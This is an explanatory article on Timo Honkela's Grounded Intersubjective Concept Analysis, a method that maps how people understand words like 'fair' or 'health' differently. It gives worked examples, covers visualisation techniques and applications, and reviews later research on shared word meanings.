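# Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis (GICA): Timo Honkela's method for measuring how people understand concepts differently

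## The problem GICA was built to solve

Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis (GICA) is a method for measuring and displaying differences in how people understand concepts. The Finnish computer scientist Timo Honkela and his colleagues at Aalto University published it in a technical report in 2010 and in a conference paper in 2012. The researcher first measures how strongly each person links each concept to each of several contexts, either with a questionnaire or by counting words in what people have written or said. Statistical methods then turn these measurements into maps on which people with a similar understanding lie close together. In GICA, the people (or groups) are *subjects*, the words or concepts are *objects*, and a *context* is any word, situation or theme that a subject may link to an object.

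Honkela (1962–2020) completed a doctorate at the Helsinki University of Technology in 1997, with a thesis on neural networks for language. He was later a professor at Aalto University and, from 2014 to 2018, at the University of Helsinki. In 2017 he published *Rauhankone*, a book in Finnish about a "Peace Machine", his proposal to use AI to help people live in peace.

### False agreement and false disagreement

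Speakers of the same language usually understand each other, and only an occasional breakdown reminds them that understanding takes work. *GICA*, the Aalto University web page on which the research group introduced the method, attributes these breakdowns to how people learn to talk. People learn a word by hearing and using it in many situations over many years. Those who learned it in similar situations end up with much the same concept, but those who learned it in different situations may not, even though they use the same word and have no reason to suspect a difference.

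In a *false agreement*, two sides seem to agree because they use the same words, but their opinions or outlooks differ. Suppose two sisters inherit a summer cottage and agree to share it fairly. To the elder, "fairly" means that each gets the same number of weeks, while to the younger it means that whoever pays for the repairs gets more. They don't discover the disagreement until the roof leaks and someone has to pay to fix it.

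In a *false disagreement*, by contrast, people hold similar views but have learned different expressions for them. At a school meeting, one father asks for more discipline in the classroom, and another objects that the children need calm. Both want lessons without interruptions and would welcome the same rule about phones, yet they go home thinking of each other as opponents.

Philosophers have nearly the same pair of concepts, which they call merely verbal agreement and merely verbal disagreement. Koch (2025) describes both as false impressions that arise from a misunderstanding, and notes that a merely verbal agreement can be one-sided, where only one party wrongly believes they agree. False agreement is probably harder to catch, because people who think they agree seldom ask each other what they meant.

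*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites psychological studies going back to 1978 and reports marked differences between people, both in what they take to define a concept and in which things they count as examples of it. *Alignment Games* (2026) lists lasting causes, including prior knowledge, expertise, culture and how a person acquired the concept, as well as temporary ones, including situation and mood. People in a good mood, for instance, include more in a category. A single survey therefore cannot separate real differences in understanding from the temporary effects of situation and mood.

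People differ more over the meanings of some words than others. In *Learning to Understand*, Honkela (1997) suggested that colour words stay close to what people see, while people learn abstract concepts largely through other people's descriptions, so these concepts vary much more with the cultural environment. Much public argument uses words with a subjective meaning. In a later talk, *Lessons learned in computational modeling of language learning and conceptual change*, Honkela (2013) gave "good", "fair", "useful", "scientific", "democratic" and "sustainable" as examples of such words.

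### What a word-space model leaves out

Computational linguistics already had a method for analyzing meaning when Honkela's group took up this problem. Honkela had started with an older approach, hand-written rules. In the 1980s he worked on a system that used such rules to turn typed questions about companies into database queries. By his own account, the rules took several dozen person-years to develop.

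A *word-space model* learns from text instead. It represents a word as a point or an area in a space with many dimensions. Such models are based on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that two words are similar in meaning to the extent that they occur in similar contexts (Honkela 2009, *Conceptual Autonomy of Agents*).

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which Landauer and Dumais described in 1997, is a standard example. The analyst makes a table X with one row for each word and one column for each context, usually a document, and enters in each cell how often the word occurs there. (In practice the analyst also weights the counts, so that very common words do not swamp the rest.) A row of the table is then a rough portrait of a word. Most of its cells are zero, however, and two synonyms may never share a document, so LSA compresses the table. A standard operation, singular value decomposition,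 factors it as

X = U Σ Vᵀ

where the singular values in Σ show how much of the table each underlying dimension accounts for. The analyst keeps only the k largest, often a few hundred, which leaves each word with k coordinates. Words that keep similar company now point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two words, a·b / (|a||b|), measures how alike they are. It is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when the words have nothing in common.

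The contexts in which a word appears carry a surprising amount of information about it. In 1995 Honkela, Ville Pulkki and Teuvo Kohonen took the 150 most common words of the Grimm fairy tales in English translation and gave their contexts to a *self-organizing map*, Kohonen's neural-network method for arranging data on a grid so that similar items lie close together. Honkela recounts that, although the network received no grammatical labels, the verbs gathered at the top of the map and the nouns in the opposite corner, with animate nouns apart from inanimate ones. *WordICA* (Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen, 2010) instead used independent component analysis to extract features of words from text, also without hand-made labels.

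What such a table usually lacks is a place for the speaker. Suppose that four people use the word "fair" ten times each, and that an analyst counts whether "equal" or "earned" stands nearby. The numbers here are invented:

| Speaker | "fair" near "equal" | "fair" near "earned" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 |
| **Anna and Ben pooled** | **10** | **10** |
| Carla | 5 | 5 |
| David | 5 | 5 |
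| **Carla and David pooled** | **10** | **10** |

Anna and Ben understand fairness very differently, with a cosine of 18/82, or about 0.22, between their rows. The cosine between Carla's and David's rows is 1. The two pairs have identical pooled rows, so an analyst who has only the sums cannot determine which pair disagrees. The pooled row for Anna and Ben also represents a balanced notion of fairness that neither of them holds.

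A table of words by documents keeps some trace of the speakers in its columns, because most documents have an author. But the word "fair" has only one row, so the model gives it a single point rather than a separate one for each person. This hardly matters for a search engine, which needs roughly the average usage. Finding out whether Anna and Ben mean the same thing by "fair" requires a separate row for each of them. GICA provides these rows by adding the person as a third dimension of the table, which turns it into a subject-object-context (SOC) tensor.

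Honkela thought the problem extended well beyond word spaces. At a conference on artificial agents in January 2009, he said that almost all formal and computational theories of meaning, and practically all information systems, assume that speakers share meanings. He called this assumption "simply not adequate", arguing that every speaker understands every word at least somewhat differently. Standard classifications help only partly, because people who agree to use the same list of terms may still interpret a term differently in a particular case. Honkela concluded that systems must be capable of *meaning negotiation*, in which people or machines find and reduce differences in what they mean by a word.

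### The 2008 model of communication

The group formally defined differences in meaning before it had a method for measuring them. In *Simulating processes of concept formation and communication* (2008), Honkela, Ville Könönen, Tiina Lindh-Knuutila and Mari-Sanna Paukkeri proposed a framework for communication between agents that have different conceptual models of their situation. Honkela presented the theory in 2009 under the name Intersubjective Meaning Spaces. The symbols below follow his 2013 summary.

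| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cᵢ | The concept space of agent i: a space with N dimensions and a measure of distance |
| Sᵢ | The vocabulary of agent i: a set of separate symbols, such as words |
| D | The signal space: the sounds or marks that pass between agents |
| ξᵢ: Sᵢ → Cᵢ | Agent i's own mapping from symbols to concepts |
| φᵢ: Sᵢ → D | Agent i's own mapping from symbols to signals; its inverse φᵢ⁻¹ leads from a signal back to a symbol |
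| λ: Cᵢ × Cⱼ → ℝ, i ≠ j | The distance between a point in one agent's concept space and a point in another's |
| f₁, f₂ | What agent 1 and agent 2 observe |
| s* | The symbol that agent 1 selects |
| d | The signal that agent 1 sends |

An exchange runs as follows. Agent 1 observes f₁, selects the symbol s* from its vocabulary and sends the signal d = φ₁(s*). Agent 2 receives d, recovers a symbol from its own vocabulary, s₂ = φ₂⁻¹(d), and arrives at the concept ξ₂(s₂). (Honkela's slide prints φ₁⁻¹ at this step, but by his definitions the listener's mapping is φ₂⁻¹.)

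Communication succeeds, roughly, when the listener's concept is close to what the speaker had in mind. Honkela's test is whether the listener's concept, ξ₂(s₂), is close to the listener's own observation, f₂. The two conditions are equivalent if both agents attend to the same object and perceive it alike. Since λ relates the spaces of two different agents, it can also compare their concepts directly, as λ(ξ₁(s*), ξ₂(s₂)).

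Honkela's 1997 paper describes the simplest case, in which two people divide a single continuous quantity among a few words but set different limits for each word. Suppose the quantity is room temperature and ξ returns the middle of a word's range. Agent 1 calls 18 to 23 degrees "warm", while agent 2 calls that range "cool" and uses "warm" for 23 to 28. Both are in a room at 20 degrees when agent 1 says that it is warm. Agent 2 hears the word correctly but interprets it as 25.5 degrees, which is 5.5 degrees from the temperature it observes and 5 from agent 1's concept, 20.5. If "close" means within two degrees, communication has failed.

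Comparing only the words the two use would miss both kinds of hidden misunderstanding. If they agree by telephone to keep the house warm, they only seem to agree, because their concepts of "warm" are five degrees apart. They may also quarrel over whether the room is warm or cool without really disagreeing, since one person's "warm" and the other's "cool" both mean 20.5 degrees.

None of this involves an error in transmission. In his 1949 commentary on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, Warren Weaver distinguished the technical problem of transmitting symbols accurately from the semantic problem of whether they convey the intended meaning. Honkela used that distinction to mark the limits of information theory, and the 2008 model addresses the semantic problem. He also argued that the usual notion of uncertainty in economics and decision-making covers doubt about what will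 happen but omits doubt about what the other party's words refer to, which matters a lot in many transactions.

The model is harder to apply to people than to simulated agents. A programmer can inspect an artificial agent's concept space, but nobody can directly observe a person's C₁ or ξ₁. The distance λ also presupposes a common scale, such as degrees Celsius for "warm", and "fair" has no such scale. GICA can be understood as a practical workaround. The researcher asks every person about the same contexts, and the answers give each person's concept a position on shared axes.

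### From the 1993 model to the 2012 paper

The idea of recording who is speaking goes back to Honkela's early work. In 1993 he published "Neural nets that discuss", a general model of communication based on self-organizing maps. His *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map* describes such a map as a sheet of cells that each become tuned to a certain kind of input. The best-fitting cell responds to each input, and the map learns without being given the right answers.

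In 1997, Honkela described an input for the map in three parts: the symbol, the context, and the identity of the person who uttered the symbol. He was referring back to the 1993 model and to 1991 experiments with Ari Vepsäläinen on imprecise expressions. The three parts correspond to the object, context and subject of GICA, which was not named until more than a decade later. The early design was meant to let a machine learn what each of its partners meant by a word, while GICA shows people the differences among themselves.

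Lindh-Knuutila, Honkela and Lagus (2006) next turned to simulation in *Simulating Meaning Negotiation Using Observational Language Games*. Each artificial agent formed concepts from sensory data on its own map before it learned any words. The agents then played a series of language games to learn to associate words with those concepts. They came to communicate successfully, and the researchers observed a shared vocabulary emerging. So agents that have formed their concepts separately can arrive at common words, at least in a simulated world far simpler than a human one. The 2008 paper supplied the general theory.

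In 2009 Honkela wrote a technical report, *Modeling communities of experts*, with Nina Janasik, Krista Lagus, Tiina Lindh-Knuutila, Mika Pantzar and Juha Raitio. It dealt with the conceptual grounding of expertise, which brought the work closer to the people GICA would study, specialists from different fields who have to talk to one another.

Honkela and the same five co-authors, Janasik, Lagus, Lindh-Knuutila, Pantzar and Raitio, introduced the method in *GICA* (2010), a 37-page report numbered TKK-ICS-R41. The report turned the theory into a procedure for collecting and analysing data from people. Its subtitle, "a method for enhancing mutual understanding and participation", reflects a practical aim as well as a scientific one.

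*Subjects on objects in contexts*, the second GICA publication, appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) in 2012. The Laboratory of Computer and Information Science's *Publications by Timo Honkela* lists its authors as Honkela, Raitio, Lagus, Ilari T. Nieminen, Nina Honkela and Pantzar. The nine-page paper presented GICA to neural-network researchers as a way to "quantify epistemological subjectivity" and demonstrated it on health-related concepts and US presidents' State of the Union addresses.

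## How to carry out a GICA analysis

A GICA analysis starts with the choice of subjects, objects and contexts. It can end with the researcher taking a map of the results back to the participants. The Aalto University group looked for groupings of objects and contexts as well as of people.

### Choosing subjects, objects and contexts

The objects are usually the easiest to choose, since they are the words that keep coming up in a discussion. Choosing the subjects takes more thought, because a small group contains only part of the variety in a population. Piantadosi, Kidd and their co-authors collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words from two domains and clustered the answers. They found at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning even for common nouns. If a word had ten equally common variants, a group of ten people would on average contain six or seven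 of them. With thirty equally common variants, the group would contain eight or nine, so almost everyone in it would mean something different by the word.

The contexts determine which differences the analysis can find. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* explains that psychologists distinguish a concept's intension, the properties that decide what falls under it, from its extension, the things it applies to. A context can be either a property or a case. "Reward for effort" is a property that someone may expect of a fair arrangement, while "paying night nurses more than day nurses" is a case that they may or may not call fair. People who agree on the properties can still disagree about the cases, so it is probably wise to include both.

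The instructions should also describe a particular situation. According to *Alignment Games*, people are less certain which parts of a concept matter when the situation is broad, such as designing a campaign poster for months of use, than when it is narrow, such as refining a poster for one office event. If one person rates "fair" with this year's bonus in mind and another thinks of the whole tax system, their ratings may differ for that reason alone.

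The time needed for rating also limits how many objects and contexts a study can include. Each subject rates every object in every context, so twenty objects and twenty contexts require 400 ratings, which take more than half an hour at five seconds each.

### Collecting a value from every subject

Honkela called the step of collecting a separate value from each person *subjectification*. The values fill the SOC tensor, in which x(i, j, k) is the strength of the link that subject i makes between object j and context k.

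An ordinary opinion survey skips this step. Honkela (2020), in *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat*, a Finnish essay on how academic disciplines differ, argued that it is not enough to ask people whether something is fair. People understand the word "fair" differently, so a statistical test on their answers can be much less exact than it looks. He still thought subjectivity could be studied exactly, using methods for meaning negotiation.

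In an invented example, three colleagues, Anna, Ben and Carla, have to divide a bonus. Each rates how strongly the words "fair" and "equal" go with each of three contexts, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

| Subject and object | Equal shares | Reward for effort | Help for need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "fair" | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Anna, "equal" | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, "fair" | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben, "equal" | 5 | 1 | 3 |
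| Carla, "fair" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla, "equal" | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The distance between two people's versions of a word is the square root of the summed squared differences between their ratings. For "fair", the distance is √(4² + 4² + 0²) = 5.66 between Anna and Ben, 5 between Ben and Carla, and 1 between Anna and Carla. For "equal", the largest distance is 2, between Anna and Ben. So the three colleagues understand "equal" in much the same way, but Ben understands "fair" differently from Anna and Carla.

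Ratings are one of several possible sources for the numbers.

| Source | What x(i, j, k) would record | Status in GICA | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey ratings | How strongly the subject says that object and context go together | Used, for health-related concepts | Rating habits and random error |
| Word counts | How often the subject uses the context word near the object word | Used, for US presidents' speeches | Many empty cells |
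| Reaction times | How quickly the subject connects the two | Proposed only | Some people are faster at everything |
| Brain measurements | How the subject's brain responds to the two together | Proposed only | Cost, and the choice of one number to stand for a scan |

Ratings fill every cell, but they depend on what people can report about their own concepts. Word counts show how people use a word when nobody is asking them about it, and researchers can collect them from texts by people who have died. But the counts also depend on a text's topic. A politician who spends the year on a tax bill will often use "fair" near "tax", whatever else the word means to her. Reaction times can mislead because someone who has argued for years that fairness is *not* equality would still connect the two words quickly.

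Later researchers extended the text-based approach. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* reports that Johns (2024) built a separate model of word meaning for each person from Reddit posts and found little alignment between individuals. *New paper* (2024), a notice from SODAS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, introduces "dialectograms", which use word embeddings (positions that a model learns for words from text) to map how communities use words differently. In GICA's terms, the subjects are groups.

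The survey route resembles Q methodology, which the British physicist and psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935. A Q researcher gathers statements about a topic, narrows them down, often to a few dozen, and asks each participant to arrange them on a grid according to their own point of view. The researcher then uses factor analysis to group participants with similar arrangements, and interprets each group's typical arrangement, often after interviewing some of the group's members.

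Q methodology and GICA can both be used to find groups of people with a similar outlook. In a Q study, Anna and Ben could both place the statement "The bonus should be fair" at the top of the grid, and the factor analysis would count this as similarity even if they understood "fair" differently. An interview might reveal the difference. GICA participants instead rate the word itself in each context. Q methodology has the advantage that participants must weigh the statements against one another, whereas a GICA participant can give every context a 5. The two methods can also be combined by having participants rank the contexts separately for each word and filling a SOC tensor with the ranks.

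### Flattening the tensor

Most statistical methods require a table with rows and columns, so the researcher flattens the three-way table into a two-way one. The values stay the same, but the researcher has to choose what counts as a row, and this choice determines which question they can answer with the analysis.

With one row per person, the example becomes a 3×6 table:

| | "fair", shares | "fair", effort | "fair", need | "equal", shares | "equal", effort | "equal", need |
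|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

This arrangement shows which people understand the whole set of concepts similarly. Across both words, the distance between Anna and Carla is 1.41, between Ben and Carla 5.10, and between Anna and Ben 6.

The earlier table of ratings is already the 6×3 flattening. Each row is one person's version of one word, so the researcher can compare one person's version of a word with another person's version of a different word. Ben's "equal" and Anna's "fair" are both (5, 1, 3). If Anna calls for a fair bonus and Ben calls for an equal one, they may be arguing even though they want the same thing. If both call for a fair bonus, they seem to agree but mean different things by "fair".

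With one row per word, the table is 2×9:

| | Anna: shares, effort, need | Ben: shares, effort, need | Carla: shares, effort, need |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fair" | 5, 1, 3 | 1, 5, 3 | 5, 2, 3 |
| "equal" | 5, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 3 | 5, 1, 2 |

This flattening shows which words the group as a whole treats as similar. The rows for the two words are 6.16 apart. Ben accounts for 32 of the squared distance of 38, so most of the difference between the words comes from him. In a study with twenty objects, the same flattening would give a map of the group's vocabulary.

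Transposing the 6×3 table makes the contexts the rows and shows which of them are rated similarly. In this example, "equal shares" and "reward for effort" are near opposites because their ratings add up to 6 in five of the six cases.

### From the table to a map

A table with hundreds of columns describes points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so every method of drawing it as a two-dimensional map loses some information. The GICA literature lists several suitable methods, which differ in what they are designed to preserve.

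Principal component analysis (PCA) preserves as much of the variance as possible. It subtracts each column's average, finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. In the 3×6 table, the first direction carries 97% of the variance. Anna scores 2.3 on it, Carla 1.4 and Ben −3.7. Ben is far from the others mainly because he links "fair" to effort and not to equal shares. PCA shows one large contrast like this well, but a small, consistent difference can be lost with the directions the analyst discards.

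Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points on a map so that the distances between them match the distances in the data as closely as possible. In a common version, the computer moves the points until the sum of (D − d)² over all pairs is as small as possible, where D is the distance in the data and d the distance on the map. Three people always fit exactly, because any three distances of this kind form a triangle or a straight line, but larger groups usually don't. Because the errors are squared, a small percentage error in a long distance can outweigh a large percentage error in a short one, so close neighbours may end up in the wrong order.

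A self-organizing map preserves neighbourhoods instead. Each cell of its grid holds a model row m. For every data row x, the computer finds the cell whose m is closest to x, and then moves that cell and its neighbours on the grid a little towards x:

m ← m + h·(x − m)

where h is largest at the best-fitting cell and shrinks with distance from it and over time. After many rounds, Anna and Carla would probably share a cell or sit side by side. But the number of cells between them and Ben is not a measure of distance, because the grid stretches where there are many data and shrinks where there are few.

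The Neighborhood Retrieval Visualizer (NeRV), which Jarkko Venna, Samuel Kaski and colleagues developed at the same university, treats reading a map as a search. Someone looks at Anna's point and wants to know who thinks as she does. The map can mislead them by showing a false neighbour, whose ratings are really quite different, or by placing a true neighbour far away. NeRV calculates for each point i how likely every other point is to be its neighbour in the data (pᵢ) and on the map (qᵢ), and minimises

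λ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ) + (1 − λ) Σᵢ KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. The first sum mainly penalises missed neighbours and the second mainly false ones, and the analyst weights the two by setting λ between 0 and 1. For a workshop on hidden misunderstandings, a low λ seems safer because it gives more weight to avoiding false neighbours, which make people appear to agree when they don't.

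### What flattening loses

PCA would give the same map of Anna, Ben and Carla if someone shuffled the six columns of the 3×6 table, because it doesn't take into account that two of the columns concern need or that three belong to "fair". It also doesn't take into account that two of the rows in the 6×3 table come from the same person. Similarly, when analysts of brain scans string a three-dimensional image into one long row, they lose the information about which points were next to each other.

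The lost structure can matter. The difference between Ben's and Anna's ratings for equal shares, minus the same difference for reward for effort, is (1 − 5) − (5 − 1) = −8 for "fair" and (5 − 5) − (1 − 1) = 0 for "equal". If Ben simply valued effort more than Anna did, whatever the word, the two results would be the same. Because they differ, the disagreement depends on person, word and context together, and no sum of effects that each involve only two of these can reproduce the ratings.

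Juha Raitio, Tapani Raiko and Honkela published models in 2012 that keep the three dimensions separate. They designed them for counts of how often each subject used each term in each context. A *bilinear* term in such a model multiplies two sets of scores, and can capture a simpler pattern, such as a word's usual contexts across all speakers. A *trilinear* term multiplies three:

Σᵣ a(i, r) · b(j, r) · c(k, r)

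with a score for the subject, one for the object and one for the context in each component r. The researchers combined the two and required scores to average zero, so that the simple patterns and the complicated ones stay apart. An analyst then has to decide how many terms of each type to include. Their procedure adds terms step by step and uses cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts data that it has not been fitted to, to guide the choice.

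The procedure worked reliably on synthetic data, where the researchers had built in the structure and could check the results against it. These tests don't show how much trilinear structure real speech contains, or whether a typical survey or text collection is large enough to reveal it.

### How an analysis can go wrong

The choice of contexts can make people appear to agree when they don't. All three colleagues gave "fair" a 3 for help for need, so if the researcher had asked only about need, every distance for "fair" would have been 0 and the map would have shown no disagreement. Near-duplicate contexts can exaggerate disagreement. If the questionnaire had also included "reward for hard work", and everyone had rated it the same as "reward for effort", the distance between Anna and Ben would have risen from 5.66 to 6.93 without any new disagreement. People may also understand the contexts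 themselves differently. For example, Anna and Ben may not mean the same thing by "need". GICA assumes that everyone understands the contexts the same way, and the researcher cannot check this from the ratings alone.

Rating habits are another source of error. A fourth colleague, Dan, rates "fair" (4, 1, 2), one point below Carla's (5, 2, 3) in every context, so the distance between them is √3, or about 1.73. But Dan may just tend to give lower ratings. The usual correction is to subtract each row's mean, 3.33 for Carla and 2.33 for Dan, from its ratings. Both rows become (1.67, −1.33, −0.33), and the distance falls to 0.

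But Dan may have meant what he wrote. If fairness to him is mostly about keeping promises, which was not on the list, then all three contexts really are weaker parts of it for him than for Carla, and the correction erases that difference. From one row there is no way to tell. A better approach is to have everyone rate a range of unrelated words as well, and subtract each person's average over all of them. If Dan is low on everything, the habit goes away; if he is low only on "fair", most of the difference survives. (A fixed grid in Q methodology gives everyone the same average and the same spread, so it removes rating habits by design and carries the same risk.)

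Random error may be the larger problem. In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025) separated the sources of variation in answers to political questions. On average, 76% of the variance was valid and 23% was random error, while question format and a tendency to agree with everything contributed little. Five-point scales generally did better than eleven-point ones, which supports using a short scale. Respondents with less political sophistication gave less reliable answers. A similar pattern in a GICA study could make less informed participants' understanding look more varied than it is.

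As a rough calculation, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and 23% of their variance is random, two people with identical concepts will typically be about 1.4 apart over three contexts. Anna and Carla's distance of 1 on "fair" is therefore no evidence that they differ, but Ben is much further from both of them than random variation would typically explain. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show how much their ratings change.

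With word counts, the problem is instead empty cells. Fifty speakers, twenty objects and a hundred contexts make 100,000 cells. If each speaker uses each object word thirty times, with one listed context word nearby each time, there are only 30,000 occurrences to count, so at least 70% of the cells are empty. An empty cell does not mean that the speaker rejects the link between the object and the context. If a speaker makes a link twice on average in texts of a given length, about one in seven of those texts will still lack it by chance. The analyst should merge or drop rare contexts, and should compare proportions rather than raw counts because longer texts produce higher counts.

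An accurate table can still produce a misleading map. If four people each give a 5 to a different one of four contexts and a 1 to the rest, every pair of people is the same distance apart (5.66), but four points on a flat page cannot all be equally far apart. If the computer places them at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, and a viewer sees two pairs of opposites that do not exist in the ratings. Before interpreting a cluster, the researcher should check it against the original distances and redraw the map several times, leaving out a different context each time.

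### Taking the map back to the participants

Participants may need the map more than they expect. Piantadosi, Kidd and their co-authors found that people are unaware of how much word meanings vary and have a strong bias towards assuming that others mean the same things by words as they do.

The researcher should ideally show the ratings next to the map, because a dot far from the others shows only that Ben is unusual. With the ratings, Ben and Anna can discuss why he gave effort a 5 and she gave it a 1. Dan can say whether he rates everything low or thinks fairness is about promises, and Anna can ask what Ben means by "need". If an answer reveals a missing context, the group can add it and rate again. The colleagues may also decide to stop using the word "fair" and vote on how to divide the bonus. If they repeat the ratings and Ben's are closer to Anna's, he may have come to understand the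 word as she does, or he may just have learned which answer his colleagues expect.

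## What the applications of GICA found

Honkela's group applied GICA to a health questionnaire and to speeches by US presidents. The group presented both applications as demonstrations of the method, so they are better evidence that GICA can produce a map than that the map is accurate.

### Health concepts at Vierumäki

The questionnaire data came from a camp that EIT ICT Labs, a European innovation organisation, held at Vierumäki in southern Finland on 26–29 October 2010. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they linked each health-related concept, such as "fitness", to each context.

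"Fitness" suits such a study because people can value it for different reasons. In an invented example, a marathon runner might link it to competition and discipline, while someone recovering from an operation might link it to sleep and climbing the stairs. Both would probably tell an interviewer that fitness matters to them. Their ratings would show the difference if the contexts included some of these things.

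Ratings from one innovation camp can't show how common a particular understanding of "fitness" is, because the people who attend are not a cross-section of the public. That limitation is acceptable in a demonstration, but a city planning a health campaign would need a representative sample.

### "Health" in the State of the Union addresses

The second study used the State of the Union address, the US president's annual message to Congress. Each president was a subject. To fill the SOC tensor, the researchers counted how often a president used an object word near a context word, with a window of 30 words, as Honkela explained in his 2013 talk. One of the words they analysed was "health".

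Thirty words is a sentence or two of a speech, so the counts depend heavily on topic. Suppose two presidents use "health" in exactly the same way. When they discuss insurance, "cost" appears near "health" 80% of the time, and when they discuss epidemics, 10% of the time. The first president uses "health" nine times about insurance for every time about epidemics, and the second does the reverse. "Cost" then appears near 73% of the first president's uses and 17% of the second's, and the map places them far apart. If the analyst counted the two topics separately, the difference would vanish.

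Simon Durstewitz and Denis Buehler make a similar objection to all studies of this kind in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*. People choose what to talk about and adapt their language to the audience and genre, so they can use a word differently without understanding it differently. Part of this objection applies less to State of the Union addresses than to most texts, since the genre and official audience stay much the same. But each president speaks in his own period, with its own wars, laws and recessions, so comparing presidents also means comparing periods.

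*Lexical shifts, substantive changes, and continuity in State of the Union discourse* (2015), another analysis of the addresses, traced groups of related terms from 1790 to 2014 and identified the US entry into the First World War in 1917 as the decisive transition to modern political language. A map that included presidents from before and after that year would probably separate them by period, even if they meant the same thing by "health".

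The 2015 study also found that, beneath changes in content, presidents kept describing the main tasks of government in similar ways. This is close to a false disagreement spread over two centuries, because the words changed more than the concerns behind them. A direct comparison of word counts would tend to show the change but not the continuity.

A defender of GICA could reply that topic and meaning can't be fully separated. If a president brings up insurance whenever he mentions health, in good years and bad, then insurance is arguably part of what "health" means to him. The distributional hypothesis, which underlies word-space models, supports this view. But the reply is convincing only if the pattern persists when the agenda changes. An analyst could check this by treating each address as a separate subject. If one president's addresses from different years lie as far apart as those of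 different presidents, the map mainly shows the agenda. Comparing an outgoing president's last address with his successor's first would also help, since the two men face nearly the same events.

### How differences in meaning affect a survey

In 2014 Sintonen, Raitio and Honkela studied how variation in meaning affects survey results. People can give different answers because they have understood the question differently, and the pollster then reports a difference of opinion. This is the reverse of the problem with the presidents, whose word counts can differ even when they mean the same thing.

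Suppose a pollster asks residents of two towns whether fitness is important to them. In both towns, 30% of those who take "fitness" to mean sport say yes, as do 90% of those who take it to mean everyday health. If 80% of the first town think of sport and 20% think of everyday health, and the shares are reversed in the second, 42% say yes in the first town and 78% in the second. The pollster sees a gap of 36 percentage points, even though residents who understand the word the same way are equally likely to say yes in both towns.

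The usual checks on a questionnaire would probably not catch this. A resident who always takes "fitness" to mean sport will answer consistently, so her interpretation doesn't show up as random error. Even the variance that Backström and colleagues counted as valid could include stable differences in how respondents understood the questions. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the misleading gap more precise. GICA could help if the pollster also asked residents to rate "fitness" in several contexts and then compared those who gave similar ratings.

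### Later measurements of differences in meaning

Researchers have recently tried to avoid the problem of topics by giving everyone the same task. Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts in their own words: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. Each definition had to complete a given opening, such as "A plant is...", and be 100 to 150 characters long. A sentence encoder, a language model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, then turned each definition into a point in a 768-dimensional space.

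The researchers calculated the dissimilarity between every two people's definitions of a concept as

δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the two points as seen from the origin. They called 1 minus the average dissimilarity the concept's *sharedness*. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", which correspond to average cosines of 0.57 and 0.69. For comparison, the average cosine between definitions of "rose" and definitions of "flower" was 0.60. By this measure, then, two people's definitions of "plant" are typically a little less alike than a definition of a rose and a definition of a flower. (The encoder may not distinguish equally well in all areas of meaning, so comparisons between concepts are rough.)

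In each of the three families, the broadest concept was the least shared. If this also holds for words used in public debate, a group that argues about "wellbeing" should expect more hidden differences than one that argues about "sleep". The study didn't test this, since all nine concepts are things people can see or play. Also, four-fifths of the participants were not native English speakers, so some of the variation may reflect their command of the language.

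Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether people's definitions predict their choices. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of a concept, for example an oak in a wild forest or an orchid in a pot for "plant". The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition. This prediction was correct 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who saw an item again repeated their choice 89.3% of the time.

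Another randomly chosen participant's definition predicted a person's choice 60.6% of the time, only 2.4 percentage points less often than the person's own definition. So most of what the definitions revealed was common to everyone, and the personal part was real but small. This is discouraging for any method that maps individuals, although a richer set of answers than one short sentence might reveal more.

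Durstewitz and Buehler also found that between 65% and 73% of the variation in distances between pairs of people came from some people being consistently closer to or further from everyone else. They call this share *idiosyncrasy*. The result is much weaker than it looks, because each person defined each concept only once. An odd choice of words on the day can put a definition far from all the others, just as an unusual understanding of the concept can, so the figure can't show that the differences are stable.

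Studies that measure the same people repeatedly provide better evidence of stability. In several that the paper reviews, people agreed with their own earlier answers much more than with other people's. In a 2025 brain study, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues similarly found that person-specific patterns explained over 30% of the variance in a participant's own brain responses and less than 2% in other people's.

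Petrenco and Günther (2026) represented each person's concept by the average position of the words that the person associated with it, and their estimates were substantially less accurate for individuals than for groups. This is a reason for GICA studies with little data to treat a profession or a department as the subject, rather than an individual. However, a group's average can hide disagreements within it.

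Durstewitz alone wrote a second paper with the same main title, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, which covers far more concepts with less information about each. It uses the Small World of Words, a collection of the first three words that people think of when given a cue word. Durstewitz analysed 721,353 sets of answers for 7,619 concepts and found that concrete concepts were more shared than abstract ones, as Honkela had suggested in 1997. But the correlation was only 0.17 after adjusting for words with several senses, so concreteness accounts for less than 3% of the variation in sharedness.

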